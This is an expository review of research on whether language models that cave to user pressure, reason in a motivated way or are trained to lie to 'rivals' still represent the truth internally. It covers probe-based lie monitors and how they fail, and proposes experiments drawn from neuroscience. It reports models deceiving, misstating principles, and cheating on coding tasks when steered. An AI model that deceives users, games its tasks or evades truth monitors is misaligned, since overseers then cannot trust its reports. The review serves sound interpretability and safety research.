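Yang and Yeung tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, with about 7 and 3 billion parameters. They recorded each model's answer without pressure, then counted how often various changes to the prompt reversed that answer.

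| Change to the prompt | Answers reversed, 7B | Answers reversed, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Different style | 0% | 0% |
| Different prestige | 0% | 0% |
| Pressure without evidence | 77% | 91% |
| Evidence now favours the other state | 98% | 92% |
| Reliable user disagrees | 60% | 92% |
| User no better than chance disagrees | 54% | 92% |

The zeros show that the models did not change their answers in response to just any alteration, but not that pressure caused them to switch, since a change of style may not mention the other answer. A prompt that mentioned the other answer without urging it would be a closer comparison.

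Both models also made little use of the user's stated reliability. The larger one reversed its answer almost as often for a user described as no better than chance as for one described as reliable, and the smaller one did so equally often for both. Some of the reversals may therefore come from weighing testimony badly rather than from a preference for agreeing with the user.

To find where the 7B model settled on an answer, the researchers copied activations from one run into another. Copying them at layer 24 of 28 from a run with the opposite answer reversed the decision 95% of the time, compared with 3% when the source run had the same answer. They then ran each pressured prompt again without the pressure and copied the activations from layers 24 to 27 of that run into the pressured one. The model returned to its original answer in every case, and it still changed its answer when the evidence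 justified a change.

Yang and Yeung describe pressure as causing a failure at the reporting stage that leaves the model's underlying belief recoverable. But the "belief" is the answer the model gave without pressure, and their correction brings that answer in from another run. The correction would work equally well if pressure had erased every trace of the answer from the pressured run.

A simpler version of the correction is more informative because it uses no second run. The researchers trained a small add-on to restore the original answer from the pressured run's activations. It succeeded in 73% of 50 cases, while the model without it kept its original answer 28% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the pressured run often retains enough information to recover the answer. That information might be the answer itself or only signals from which the add-on could compute it.

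### A preference produced by training

A partisan already has a preference before the experiment begins, unlike a model responding to a hint or an insistent user. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, came closer to the partisan's situation by training a preference into Llama 3 8B Instruct. In one version, they rewarded the model for recommending an immediate payoff over a larger, delayed one, then gave it written principles that called for the delayed option. Other versions rewarded the delayed option, safe choices, risky choices or compliance with harmful requests. In every version, the principles conflicted with the trained preference.

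As training went on, the models followed the principles less and wrote more reasoning that distorted the principles to fit the trained choice. One model chose the immediate payoff despite a principle about creating long-term value, and played down the delayed reward by writing "I may not even need it in a year". A second model rated how motivated the reasoning was from 1 to 5. In a check of 50 examples, one researcher's rating was within one point of the model's in 46.

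Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from a chain of thought that misdescribes how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought can accurately describe biased reasoning and still persuade another model that is checking for violations.

The preference came from training, so the model had it before reading the question, and reversing the rewards reversed the bias. That makes it a better counterpart to a partisan's loyalty than an expert's opinion in the prompt is. But most of the questions asked for a recommendation, so the model often had no fact to record and then deny. Howe and Carroll also judged the reasoning from its text alone, without measuring the models' activations, so their experiment cannot show whether training changed how the models represented the principles or only how they used them.

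## What a truth signal in a model's activations shows, 2025 to 2026

When a model gives a false answer while a probe on its activations picks out the true one, this does not by itself show that the model knew the truth and withheld it. Zou and colleagues made that inference when they said that Llama 2 "knowingly" departed from its own concept of truth. Nor does a probe's failure show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

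Both conclusions can be wrong. A successful probe may have detected something copied from the prompt, or a property that usually accompanies truth, such as how probable a sentence is. The model also may not use what the probe found. A failed probe may have measured something other than truth that happened to match it in the probe's training examples.

The second mistake is easy to make with hints. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on questions that a model answers correctly, then applies it to questions where a hint has led the model to a wrong answer. If the probe favours the hinted answer, the hint may have distorted how the model represents the truth, or the probe may have tracked the model's answer all along, since that answer was the true one on every training question.

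### Models told to deceive

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" under three prompts. One told the model to be honest and assess the statement correctly, one told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly, and one gave neither instruction. On simple affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97% under the honest prompt to 10% under the deceptive one, and that of Gemma-2-9B fell from 98% to 16%. Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the deceptive instruction and still got 92% right.

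Long and colleagues trained probes on the residual streams of Llama and Gemma, at the last token before the answer. Under all three prompts, the probes accurately predicted the answer that the prompt called for. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. They conclude that "the model's factual signal is preserved" and suggest that later layers switch the answer.

The probes alone cannot establish this. The deceptive prompt always calls for the opposite of the truth, so a probe that perfectly predicts either the truth or the model's answer also predicts the other once its scores are reversed. It could be detecting either the fact that Tokyo is in Japan or the false answer the model is about to give.

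Long and colleagues also write that a single boundary predicted the right label under all three prompts, although their methods describe a separate probe for each prompt. A single boundary would count against their conclusion. To predict the answers that the honest and deceptive prompts call for, it would have to place the Tokyo statement on its "true" side under one prompt and its "false" side under the other, so it would be tracking the answer rather than whether the statement is true.

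Long and colleagues also analysed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation vector with a few features drawn from a very large set. In Llama, the deceptive prompt changed the features most between about layers 10 and 16, well before the final layers, while the honest and neutral prompts produced nearly the same features throughout. Some of the change may reflect the words "dishonest" and "incorrectly" in the deceptive prompt. The researchers acknowledge that they did not alter the activations to test what causes the false answers.

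### An ally and a rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game in which the truth can differ from the answer the model is supposed to give. The prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial (for example, K for 1 and L for 0), so a probe cannot find the answer just by detecting which letter the model is about to give.

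Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game with rewards for telling allies the truth and larger rewards for lying to rivals. By the end, the model lied to rivals on every trial and told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time.

On every ally trial, where the model is honest, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical. Labelling these trials by truth therefore gives the same training data, and the same probe, as labelling them by prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. If researchers train a truth probe on ally trials and then apply it to rival trials, the ally trials can't show whether it measures truth or the prescribed answer.

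On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Swapping them turns every positive trial into a negative one and every negative trial into a positive one, so each pair that counted as correctly ranked in the AUROC now counts as wrongly ranked (ties count as half either way). For a probe trained on ally trials and tested on rival trials, this means that

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

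The labels guarantee that the AUROC for the truth and the AUROC for the prescribed answer sum to one, so 0.1 for the truth is the same result as 0.9 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu checked 751 combinations of experiment and layer and found that the sum was always one, apart from rounding error, which confirms only that the code worked.

### Four trials by hand

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 when the true bit is 1 and −1 when the true bit is 0. The second is 3 when the prescribed answer is 1 and −3 when the prescribed answer is 0, so the prescribed answer affects the activations more strongly than the true bit does.

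| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Activations | Score, probe trained on allies | Score, probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

A probe trained on the two ally trials can use either number, since both separate the trials perfectly. The usual fitting method gives more weight to the number that varies more, here three times as much. With weights of (1, 3), the first rival trial scores 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8 and the second scores 8. The trial with a true bit of 1 gets the lower score and the trial with a prescribed answer of 1 gets the higher score, so the AUROC is 0 for the truth and 1 for the prescribed answer.

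A probe trained on all four trials, with truth as the label, has to ignore the second number, because when the true bit is 1 that number is 3 for an ally and −3 for a rival. The probe uses only the first number and ranks the rival trials correctly, with an AUROC of 1. The first number contained the true bit on every trial, including those the other probe ranked in exactly the reverse order.

### The same activations, from 0.006 to 1.000

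The trained Gemma model behaved much like this example. In its final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on new rival trials, across three separately trained copies. A probe trained on both kinds of trial, using the same activations, had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three copies. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model no longer represented the bit.

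Reversing the first probe's scores would raise 0.006 to 0.994, but the probe would then rank the ally trials backwards. Anyone monitoring a model for lies would have to know in advance when to reverse the scores.

The result shows that a linear probe can still recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The second probe had two other advantages: it trained on about twice as many trials (700 against roughly 350), and some of them were rival trials labelled with the truth. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers of trials. The method also requires labelled examples of deception, which are hard to get if nobody has caught the model lying.

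Four other models that had learned through rewards to deceive gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.056 or less for the probe trained on ally trials. So did versions of Gemma and Qwen that had only been told to deceive rivals (0.015 and 0.019). But the probe scored 0.815 on a Llama model and 0.969 on a Mistral model, both of which had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was. Training on ally trials therefore doesn't determine what a probe tracks, and the probe may or may not follow the prescribed answer.

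The failure can also be sudden. In three Llama training runs, the probe's final-layer AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals more than 90% of the time, then collapsed towards zero. A monitor that used the final layer would therefore have failed just as the model began lying consistently, although the bit remained easy to recover from the middle layers throughout.

Two other research groups have reported average AUROCs of about 0.37 for probes on deceptive models. Jayabahu claims that a score below chance is not enough to show that the truth has been lost, but does not claim that aliasing explains these groups' results.

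### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers comparing several prompts or versions of a model can get opposite results depending on whether they train a new probe for each or train one probe and apply it unchanged to all of them.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing the model. A single probe, trained with one wording and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, and the low scores could be mistaken for a reversal in how the model represents the truth.

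The gap between the two probes was largest under the strictest instruction, which was to lie to every rival without exception. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both had classified new ally trials perfectly, so both would have passed the usual check on a probe.

This can happen in the four-trial example. A probe with weights of (4, 1) scores the ally trials 7 and −7, so it separates them perfectly, as the probe with weights of (1, 3) does. But it also puts the rival trials in the correct order, scoring them 1 and −1.

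A frozen probe is not always better than a refitted one, because the representation may change. Jayabahu tested a probe trained on prompts that stated the bit. Its AUROC fell to 0.282 on prompts where the model had to work the bit out, while probes refitted on those prompts reached 1.000.

Representations can also shift within a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse, while generic facts unrelated to the conversation mostly keep their status. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe trained on a model's first answers and then frozen. After the user spoke again, the probe's readings followed whichever answer the model kept. The model may have changed its estimate of the truth, or the probe may have been partly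 tracking the model's answer from the start.

### A copy of the prompt

Jayabahu's most important caveat is that the prompt states the secret bit outright, so a probe may be scoring perfectly just by detecting a copy of those words that the model has carried forward. That would be much less interesting than detecting a judgment the model has made.

To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts that required the model to infer the bit. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. In a Gemma model told to deceive rivals, the probe trained on both kinds of trial could not recover the bit before about layer 16, but had an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could recover it by layer 4.

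The delay is good evidence that the probe was not detecting a copied word. The probe also does not seem to have computed the answer by combining which queue is longer with whether the rule contains "fewer" or "more". Separate probes detected both of these perfectly at layers 8 and 16, where the probe for the bit was still at chance. If a linear probe could have combined them, it should have succeeded at those layers too.

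The experiment does not quite repeat the main result because this Gemma model played the game poorly, lying on only 55% of rival trials and answering only 73% of ally trials correctly. Jayabahu's three attempts to use rewards to train a model to play the game with an inferred bit all failed.

### Whether the model uses the signal

Jayabahu also tested whether adding the probe's direction to the residual stream would make the model more truthful. In the Gemma model trained with rewards, adding the direction learned from both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was larger than a typical activation vector.

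A Gemma model that had only been told to deceive was easier to influence. The direction from the probe that measured the truth better had less effect on its answers than the direction from the probe trained on ally trials. When the true bit was 1, changing the strength and sign of the addition moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% with the first direction, and between 16% and 93% with the second.

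Neither result settles whether the model uses the truth. Jayabahu added the same direction on every trial, regardless of the bit's value, so a change in the answers could come from a general push towards "1". In another test, Jayabahu removed the direction and saw no change in behaviour, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly from what remained, so the model could have recovered it too.

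Tiwari, Davis and colleagues examined the question in Gemma-2-9B under Long and colleagues' deceptive condition in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They broke the model's activity into features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely each matched the direction of a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would produce fewer than one, but most of the features that best matched the probe still had no obvious role in the answer.

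When the researchers then switched off features that ranked highly on both lists, 13% to 27% of the answers changed, depending on how many features they switched off. Switching off features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of the answers, and switching off random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

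Removing even the influential features did not restore the model's honesty. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model became more likely to say "False" whether or not the statement was false, and its accuracy did not improve.

### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists debated this question first. Ritchie and colleagues criticize what they call the decoder's dictum, the idea that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of brain activity represents. They consider it similar to reverse inference, but subtler. They argue that it is false because a classifier will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

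Even when decoding correctly identifies what a brain region represents, it may do so for the wrong reason. The primary visual cortex is a good example because its function is well understood. It represents the orientation of lines, and classifiers can decode orientation from fMRI scans of it. Nobody is sure how, because the neurons that respond most to a given orientation sit in columns too small for the scanner to resolve properly. The classifiers may be using an uneven sample of those columns, a bias in how the region maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the picture.

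Successful decoding can also mislead researchers about the form of the code. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. The decoding worked because each binary number corresponds to one decimal number, even though the two systems represent numbers differently.

Ritchie and colleagues also describe a study of face-sensitive regions in monkeys. Single-neuron recordings showed that some of these regions strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but researchers could not decode this from fMRI scans of the same regions. Jayabahu's result of 0.006 has a different cause, since a language model's activations can be read without noise. In both cases, though, the decoder missed information that was there.

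A common remedy is to check whether the decoded signal predicts behaviour. In one fMRI study, two visual areas carried information about a shape's category, but decoding from one of them worked only when people answered correctly. That suggests the other area had less to do with the answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider this useful but insufficient evidence, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with the information the brain is using. The intersection information that Park and colleagues measured has the same weakness.

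Ritchie and colleagues prefer to start from a psychological theory of how people make a judgment, and test whether the structure of the brain activity predicts the details of that judgment. For instance, people should respond faster when the activity lies further from the boundary between two categories, because the evidence is clearer, and experiments have found this pattern.

### When a signal would count as a belief

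The claim that a model "knew" the truth is stronger than the claim that it contained the information, or even used it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare a probe to a brain scan that is supposed to show whether someone believes a claim. They propose four conditions that an internal signal should meet to count as belief-like, and a signal can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

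| Condition | What it requires | Jayabahu's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal is mostly right where the model ought to have true beliefs | AUROC of 1.000 when the prompt states the bit |
| Coherence | It stays consistent when a sentence is reworded, negated or combined with others | No test of negated or combined sentences |
| Uniformity | The same signal works across different subjects | A probe for the inferred bit carried over to new wordings (0.93 to 0.98), but one for the stated bit failed on the inferred bit (0.282) |
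| Use | The model relies on the signal, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Little effect from adding the signal, though the test was inconclusive |

By these standards, Jayabahu found an accurate signal that does not yet qualify as a belief, which is also the paper's conclusion. The clearest evidence against calling it a belief is that the signal transfers poorly from stated bits to inferred ones.

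A probe can be accurate without detecting truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any convenient set of test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that classified simple facts with over 80% accuracy. The training sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When the researchers added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had learned something other than truth. Leaving out negations is the same kind of mistake as training only on allies and leaving out the rival.

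Coherence has a similar problem, since "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent across a set of sentences as "this is true", and a probe that looks only for consistency may find the wrong one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) likewise cautions that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. An earlier study found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

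Use is the hardest condition to test, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. Someone informing a friend and someone misleading an enemy both do better if they know the truth, but they say opposite things. In Jayabahu's game, a model that lies to every rival must have used the stated bit somewhere, or it could not have been wrong every time. It is still unproven that the model used the particular signal the probe found.

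Herrmann and Levinstein do not specify how stable a belief should be during a conversation. If a model changes its answer under pressure and its truth signal changes too, their conditions do not determine whether the model has revised a belief or never had a stable one.

Another approach is to decide what a model believes without using a probe. *Telling FIBS* (2026) acknowledges that this is difficult in general, but counts a statement as believed if, for example, the model had to learn it to predict its training text well. This gives researchers an independent standard for testing probes on well-known facts. The standard is less helpful when a user's argument might have changed the model's belief, because training then no longer determines what the model believes.

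Even a probe that reliably detected conflict between a model's beliefs and its behaviour could miss a model that sincerely endorses its conduct. Such a model may show no conflict to detect, as Haralambiev found in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026).

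## Applying the brain-study designs to language models

Researchers could turn most of the human experiments into prompts for a language model. The order of the text would matter more than it does for a person, because it determines whether the experiment can detect an encoding fault.

### Where to put the motive

The language models in these studies are decoder-only, which means that the activity at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The term is unrelated to decoding brain activity.

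Suppose a model reads a poll about an election between two invented candidates, Alder and Birch, along with a line that gives the model a stake in who wins.

| | Evidence first | Motive first |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Of 200 voters, 93 back Alder and 107 back Birch. | You are advising Alder's campaign. |
| Second line | You are advising Alder's campaign. | Of 200 voters, 93 back Alder and 107 back Birch. |
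| Third line | How far ahead is Alder? | How far ahead is Alder? |

Suppose we change "Alder's campaign" to "Birch's campaign" in both layouts. When the evidence comes first, the activity at every token of the poll stays exactly the same in every layer, because those tokens cannot draw on text that comes after them. A probe applied there would find no effect of the motive, however biased the final answer was. When the motive comes first, the poll's tokens can draw on the line about the campaign, so the motive can change how the model encodes the poll. A test for distorted encoding therefore has to put the motive first.

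The evidence-first layout is still useful because any bias it produces must arise after the poll, when later tokens draw on it. Those tokens may hold a distorted summary of the poll, so a probe at the end of the prompt could find a poor record of it even though the original record is intact.

In a language model, a warning that comes after the evidence cannot affect the original record of that evidence. Human memory is different, because remembering something can change it. So when Tetlock found that a warning reduced biases only if it came before the information, Kunda had to infer that the warning had affected the initial encoding.

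Earlier text changes how a model represents identical later text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 two messages from a user planning an anniversary party. In one, the marriage had been "really hard" lately, and in the other "really good". Both messages described the party in the same words, but as the model processed that description, a measure of happiness differed between the two in the late layers and hardly at all in the early layers. This result makes the motive-first test worth running, but it isn't evidence of distortion, because the model could represent the mood differently and the party equally well.

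### Rivals, neutral targets and excuses

Westen's team had to use different men, with different contradictions, for the partisan's own candidate, the opponent and the neutral targets. Researchers testing a language model could use the same pair of contradictory letters throughout and change only whether the model is advising the letter-writer's campaign, the rival's, or one in another country. They could also add the control that the 2004 study lacked, a pair of letters that don't contradict each other.

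This version loses the loyalty that partisans have. "You are advising Alder's campaign" hints at what the model should say, so a model that plays down Alder's contradiction may just be doing the job it was given. It would resemble the people whom Farrow and colleagues told to fake good. Training a preference into the model, as Howe and Carroll did, gets closer to partisanship. Researchers could train one copy of a model to favour Alder and another to favour Birch, then give both the same prompt with no mention of a stake. The motive would then precede all the evidence. But the copies would have different weights, so a probe that works on one may work less well on the other for reasons unrelated to bias.

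The exculpatory statements carry over more easily. Partisans always saw the excuse after the contradiction, but researchers could run a model with the excuse before the contradiction, after it, or left out. An excuse that comes afterwards cannot alter the model's original record of the contradiction, so if it softens the rating, it does so by changing how the model uses that record at later tokens. To find out whether the softening is biased, researchers would offer the same excuse for Alder and for Birch and compare its effects.

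### Payment for accuracy

Bullock and colleagues paid people for correct answers and found that the gap between the parties' answers shrank. A promise of payment in a prompt can't reward a model, but it may work as an instruction to be accurate. If researchers put the promise after the evidence and the bias disappears, the model must have been able to recover what it needed from the earlier tokens. This is only weak evidence that the model encoded the evidence well at first, because it can still use the words of the evidence when it processes later tokens.

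Reward during training is the closest thing to real payment for a language model. Jayabahu trained models with a reward of 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 points for lying to a rival, then compared them with models that were only instructed to deceive. The two kinds of deception seemed to differ, but the difference did not recur in other model families. A study of accuracy could likewise reward one copy of a model for correct estimates and only ask another copy to be accurate.

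Training changes the model, though, whereas offering someone a dollar for a right answer leaves their brain the same. If the rewarded copy is less biased, it may have stopped misreporting what it already encoded, or it may have learned to encode evidence better.

### A commitment followed by advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, have already adapted the design in which people commit to an answer and then receive more evidence. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on 2,000 questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. After answering, the model received advice from a supposed second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, then gave a final answer. The prompt for the final answer either displayed the first answer or replaced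 it with "xx".

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were due to chance, because the researchers drew each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 75% and answers twice independently, its answers will differ 37.5% of the time. But when the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. The earlier answer carried no new evidence, so this looks like a bias towards consistency.

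Gemma gave too much weight to opposing advice relative to supporting advice. People in Kappes and colleagues' study had done the reverse and largely ignored how strongly a partner disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in Gemma's confidence with the change Bayes' theorem prescribes, because even an ideal reasoner can move further after disagreement. For example, if a model is 80% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time, agreement should raise its confidence to 90% and disagreement should lower it to 63%.

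The design also let the researchers read the model's confidence in its first answer and then hide that answer, so that the model had no record of having given it. This is impossible in people, who remember stating their confidence.

*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of conclusions that new information can weaken, found a bias closer to the human one. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of weakening updates as weakening, but was right only 20.3% of the time about whether the conclusion still followed. The model seems to have encoded the updates and then not used them, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether it drew on the same record of the update for both questions. The two studies also differ in what contradicted the model, which was a fact in *DERELAB* and an adviser, to whom a model may defer, in the other study.

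### Twelve polls and an estimate

Park and colleagues' task with twelve discs would suit a model well, because each piece of evidence and the correct answer have exact values. Polls can replace the discs. In each run, the model reads twelve polls of 200 voters, such as "107 back Alder and 93 back Birch", a 7-point lead for Alder. The text never states the lead, so a probe cannot find it just by detecting a copied number.

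After six polls, the model gives an interim answer about who is ahead. The researchers then make two copies of the text, one with the answer "Alder" and one with "Birch", and add the same six further polls to both. Each later poll therefore supports the interim answer in one copy and contradicts it in the other. Park and colleagues could not do this with people, whose choices depended on the discs they had seen.

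A decoder-only model computes the same activity for a word whether it generated the word or somebody inserted it. An inserted answer could still contradict the first six polls, so those polls should show a near tie. Other runs would replace the choice with an external cue ("a forecaster who is right 75% of the time favours Alder"), a stake ("you are advising Alder's campaign") or a neutral sentence of the same length. The choice and the cue test for confirmation bias, while the stake tests the effect of a motive, which the human experiment lacked.

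Finally, the model estimates the average lead across all twelve polls. The right answer doesn't depend on the choice, the cue or the stake. The model has to answer at once, because it might do the arithmetic if it could write out its reasoning.

To measure encoding, the researchers need a decoder that estimates each poll's lead from the model's activity at the end of that poll:

ŝ = w·r + b

Here r is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer, and w and b are fitted so that ŝ comes as close as possible to the true lead, s. The training runs contain polls but no choice, cue or stake. Each training poll is independent of the others, since otherwise the decoder might track who is ahead overall instead of the lead in the latest poll. The researchers then apply the decoder unchanged to supporting and contradicting polls, because refitting it for each condition can itself create differences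 between the conditions.

They can measure the influence of a poll directly by changing it and running the model again. Suppose they raise Alder's lead in poll 7 from 2 points to 14. The true average rises by 1 point. If E is the model's estimate and Δ means "change in", then

ΔE/Δs = (Δŝ/Δs) × (ΔE/Δŝ)

The left side is the poll's weight in the estimate. On the right, the first factor measures how fully the change reaches the decoded record (encoding), and the second measures how strongly the estimate depends on that record (readout).

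The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that when poll 7 supports the interim choice, the decoder is off by 1 point on average, the decoded lead rises by the full 12 points, and the estimate rises by 1. The table shows what the researchers might find when the same poll contradicts the choice.

| Decoder's average error | Rise in decoded lead | Rise in estimate | Hypothesis it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
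| 1 | 12 | 1.0 | No bias |
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 | Distorted encoding |
| 1 | 12 | 0.5 | Faulty readout or report |
| 2 | 9 | 0.5 | Distorted encoding together with faulty readout or report |
| 1 | 12 | 1.5 | Too much weight on contrary evidence, as with Gemma's advisers |

In the second row, the estimate still rises by one twelfth of the rise in the decoded lead, the same fraction as for a supporting poll, so the whole loss occurs before readout. In the third row, the record is intact but has half its normal influence on the estimate.

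The second row could have an innocent explanation, because halving every recorded lead loses no information (doubling restores the original). The researchers could check this by fitting another decoder to runs that contain a choice, with supporting and contradicting polls mixed together. If its error on the contradicting polls falls back to 1 point, the model has recorded the lead in a different form.

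The decoder should be simple. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, explain that a sufficiently powerful decoder can extract from an early layer anything that can be decoded from a later one. Such a decoder could always work out the lead from the voter counts, whatever the choice had done to the model's own calculation. Many neuroscientists use linear decoders to estimate what information the next stage of processing can easily use. Ivanova and colleagues caution that this is only an approximation in language models, where most steps between layers are non-linear.

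They also recommend reversing the analysis to predict the activity from the features, which shows how much of the activity each feature explains. In the poll experiment, the features would be the lead, the interim choice and their interaction. If the choice shifts the activity equally for every poll, the language model has merely recorded the choice. Distorted encoding would appear as an interaction, with the effect of the lead on the activity depending on the choice.

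The researchers could separate readout from report by adding a line after the last poll that says who will receive the estimate, such as "this figure is for the campaign's supporters" or "an auditor will check this figure". Because the line comes after the polls, it cannot alter the model's records of them. If the estimate becomes accurate only when the line mentions an auditor, that would suggest misreporting, although the mention might also lead the model to weigh the polls more carefully.

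### Copying activity between runs

The equation for ΔE/Δs holds even if the model never uses the activity that the decoder reads. The model might represent the lead in several places and base its estimate on a different copy. Intersection information has the same weakness in brain studies, but in a model researchers can intervene on the activity.

Activation patching means copying activity from one run of a model into another. Suppose poll 7 favours Alder and has half its proper weight when the interim choice is "Birch". The researchers copy the vectors at that poll's tokens from the "Alder" run into the "Birch" run, at every layer because the model draws on all the layers when it processes later tokens. If the rise in the estimate goes from 0.5 back to 1.0, the fault was in the model's record of the poll, whereas a rise that stays at 0.5 places the fault in how the model uses that record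 at later tokens.

The copied vectors may also encode that the choice was "Alder", which could raise the estimate by itself. To control for this, the researchers can patch both versions of the poll, with leads of 2 and 14 points, and subtract one estimate from the other, which would cancel the effect if it is the same in both versions.

A narrower intervention tests whether the model uses the decoded lead at all. The change

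r′ = r + 12w / (w·w)

raises the decoded lead by exactly 12 points and leaves the rest of the vector alone. If the model relies on that signal, the estimate should rise by about 1 point in a run with no bias. If the estimate doesn't move, the decoder has probably found a copy that the model ignores.

Yang and Yeung's work on pressured models shows why such tests need controls. When they removed the directions that carried the answer from layers 24 to 27, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. Removing an equal number of random directions with similar variation did just as much damage, so the drop did not show that the model needed the answer directions in particular. In a more informative test, they divided the change that made the model resist pressure into the part along the answer directions and an equally large change in other directions. The first part alone kept the original answer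 in 90% of 120 cases, and the other in 38%.

### The limits of complete access

Researchers can record everything in an open model and repeat a run exactly, neither of which is possible with a brain in a scanner. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much researchers can learn with that kind of access. They applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, as it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, and they already knew how the chip worked.

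In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors aren't specialized for a particular game, though a researcher might conclude from this result that they are. Each helps with a simple operation, such as addition, that one game needs in circumstances where the others don't. Jonas and Kording conclude that these methods would not be enough to understand the brain, even with unlimited data.

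Researchers could easily make the same mistake with a biased model. If switching off a feature removes the bias against contrary polls, the feature may look like a "motivated reasoning feature" when it is part of how the model averages numbers. Researchers could check whether switching it off also changes the estimates in runs with no choice, cue or stake. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. The poll task is closer to a single repeated operation than an open-ended political question is.

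Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about where a process happens. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of removing information about parts of speech from an early layer, which hurts the model's performance even if the model doesn't process parts of speech until several layers later.

The comparison can also benefit neuroscience. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that researchers should try out their methods on artificial networks, which they can observe and manipulate perfectly. The disc experiment would be a good candidate for this. Researchers could add noise to a model's record of contrary polls, then reduce its activity to at most 15 patterns, as Park and colleagues did with each brain area. They could then check whether intersection information and the measure of encoding correctly identify the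 fault. If these measures missed it, the finding that people encode contrary discs normally would look less secure.

### Threat, identity and relief

Several explanations of the human results depend on feelings. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that contrary arguments threaten a person's identity, and Westen suggested that partisans get relief and reward from explaining away a contradiction. Language models have internal patterns that correspond to emotions, but researchers have not established that these are counterparts to human feelings.

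Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity across the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions to get an emotion vector. Steering the model, by adding a vector to its activity or subtracting one, changed its behaviour. In programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it.

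| In people | Nearest counterpart in a model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Felt threat | Activity along the "afraid" or "desperate" vector | Evidence that the model feels anything, and a body that reacts |
| Partisan identity | A preference produced by training | An attachment to a group, and a sense of self for an argument to threaten |
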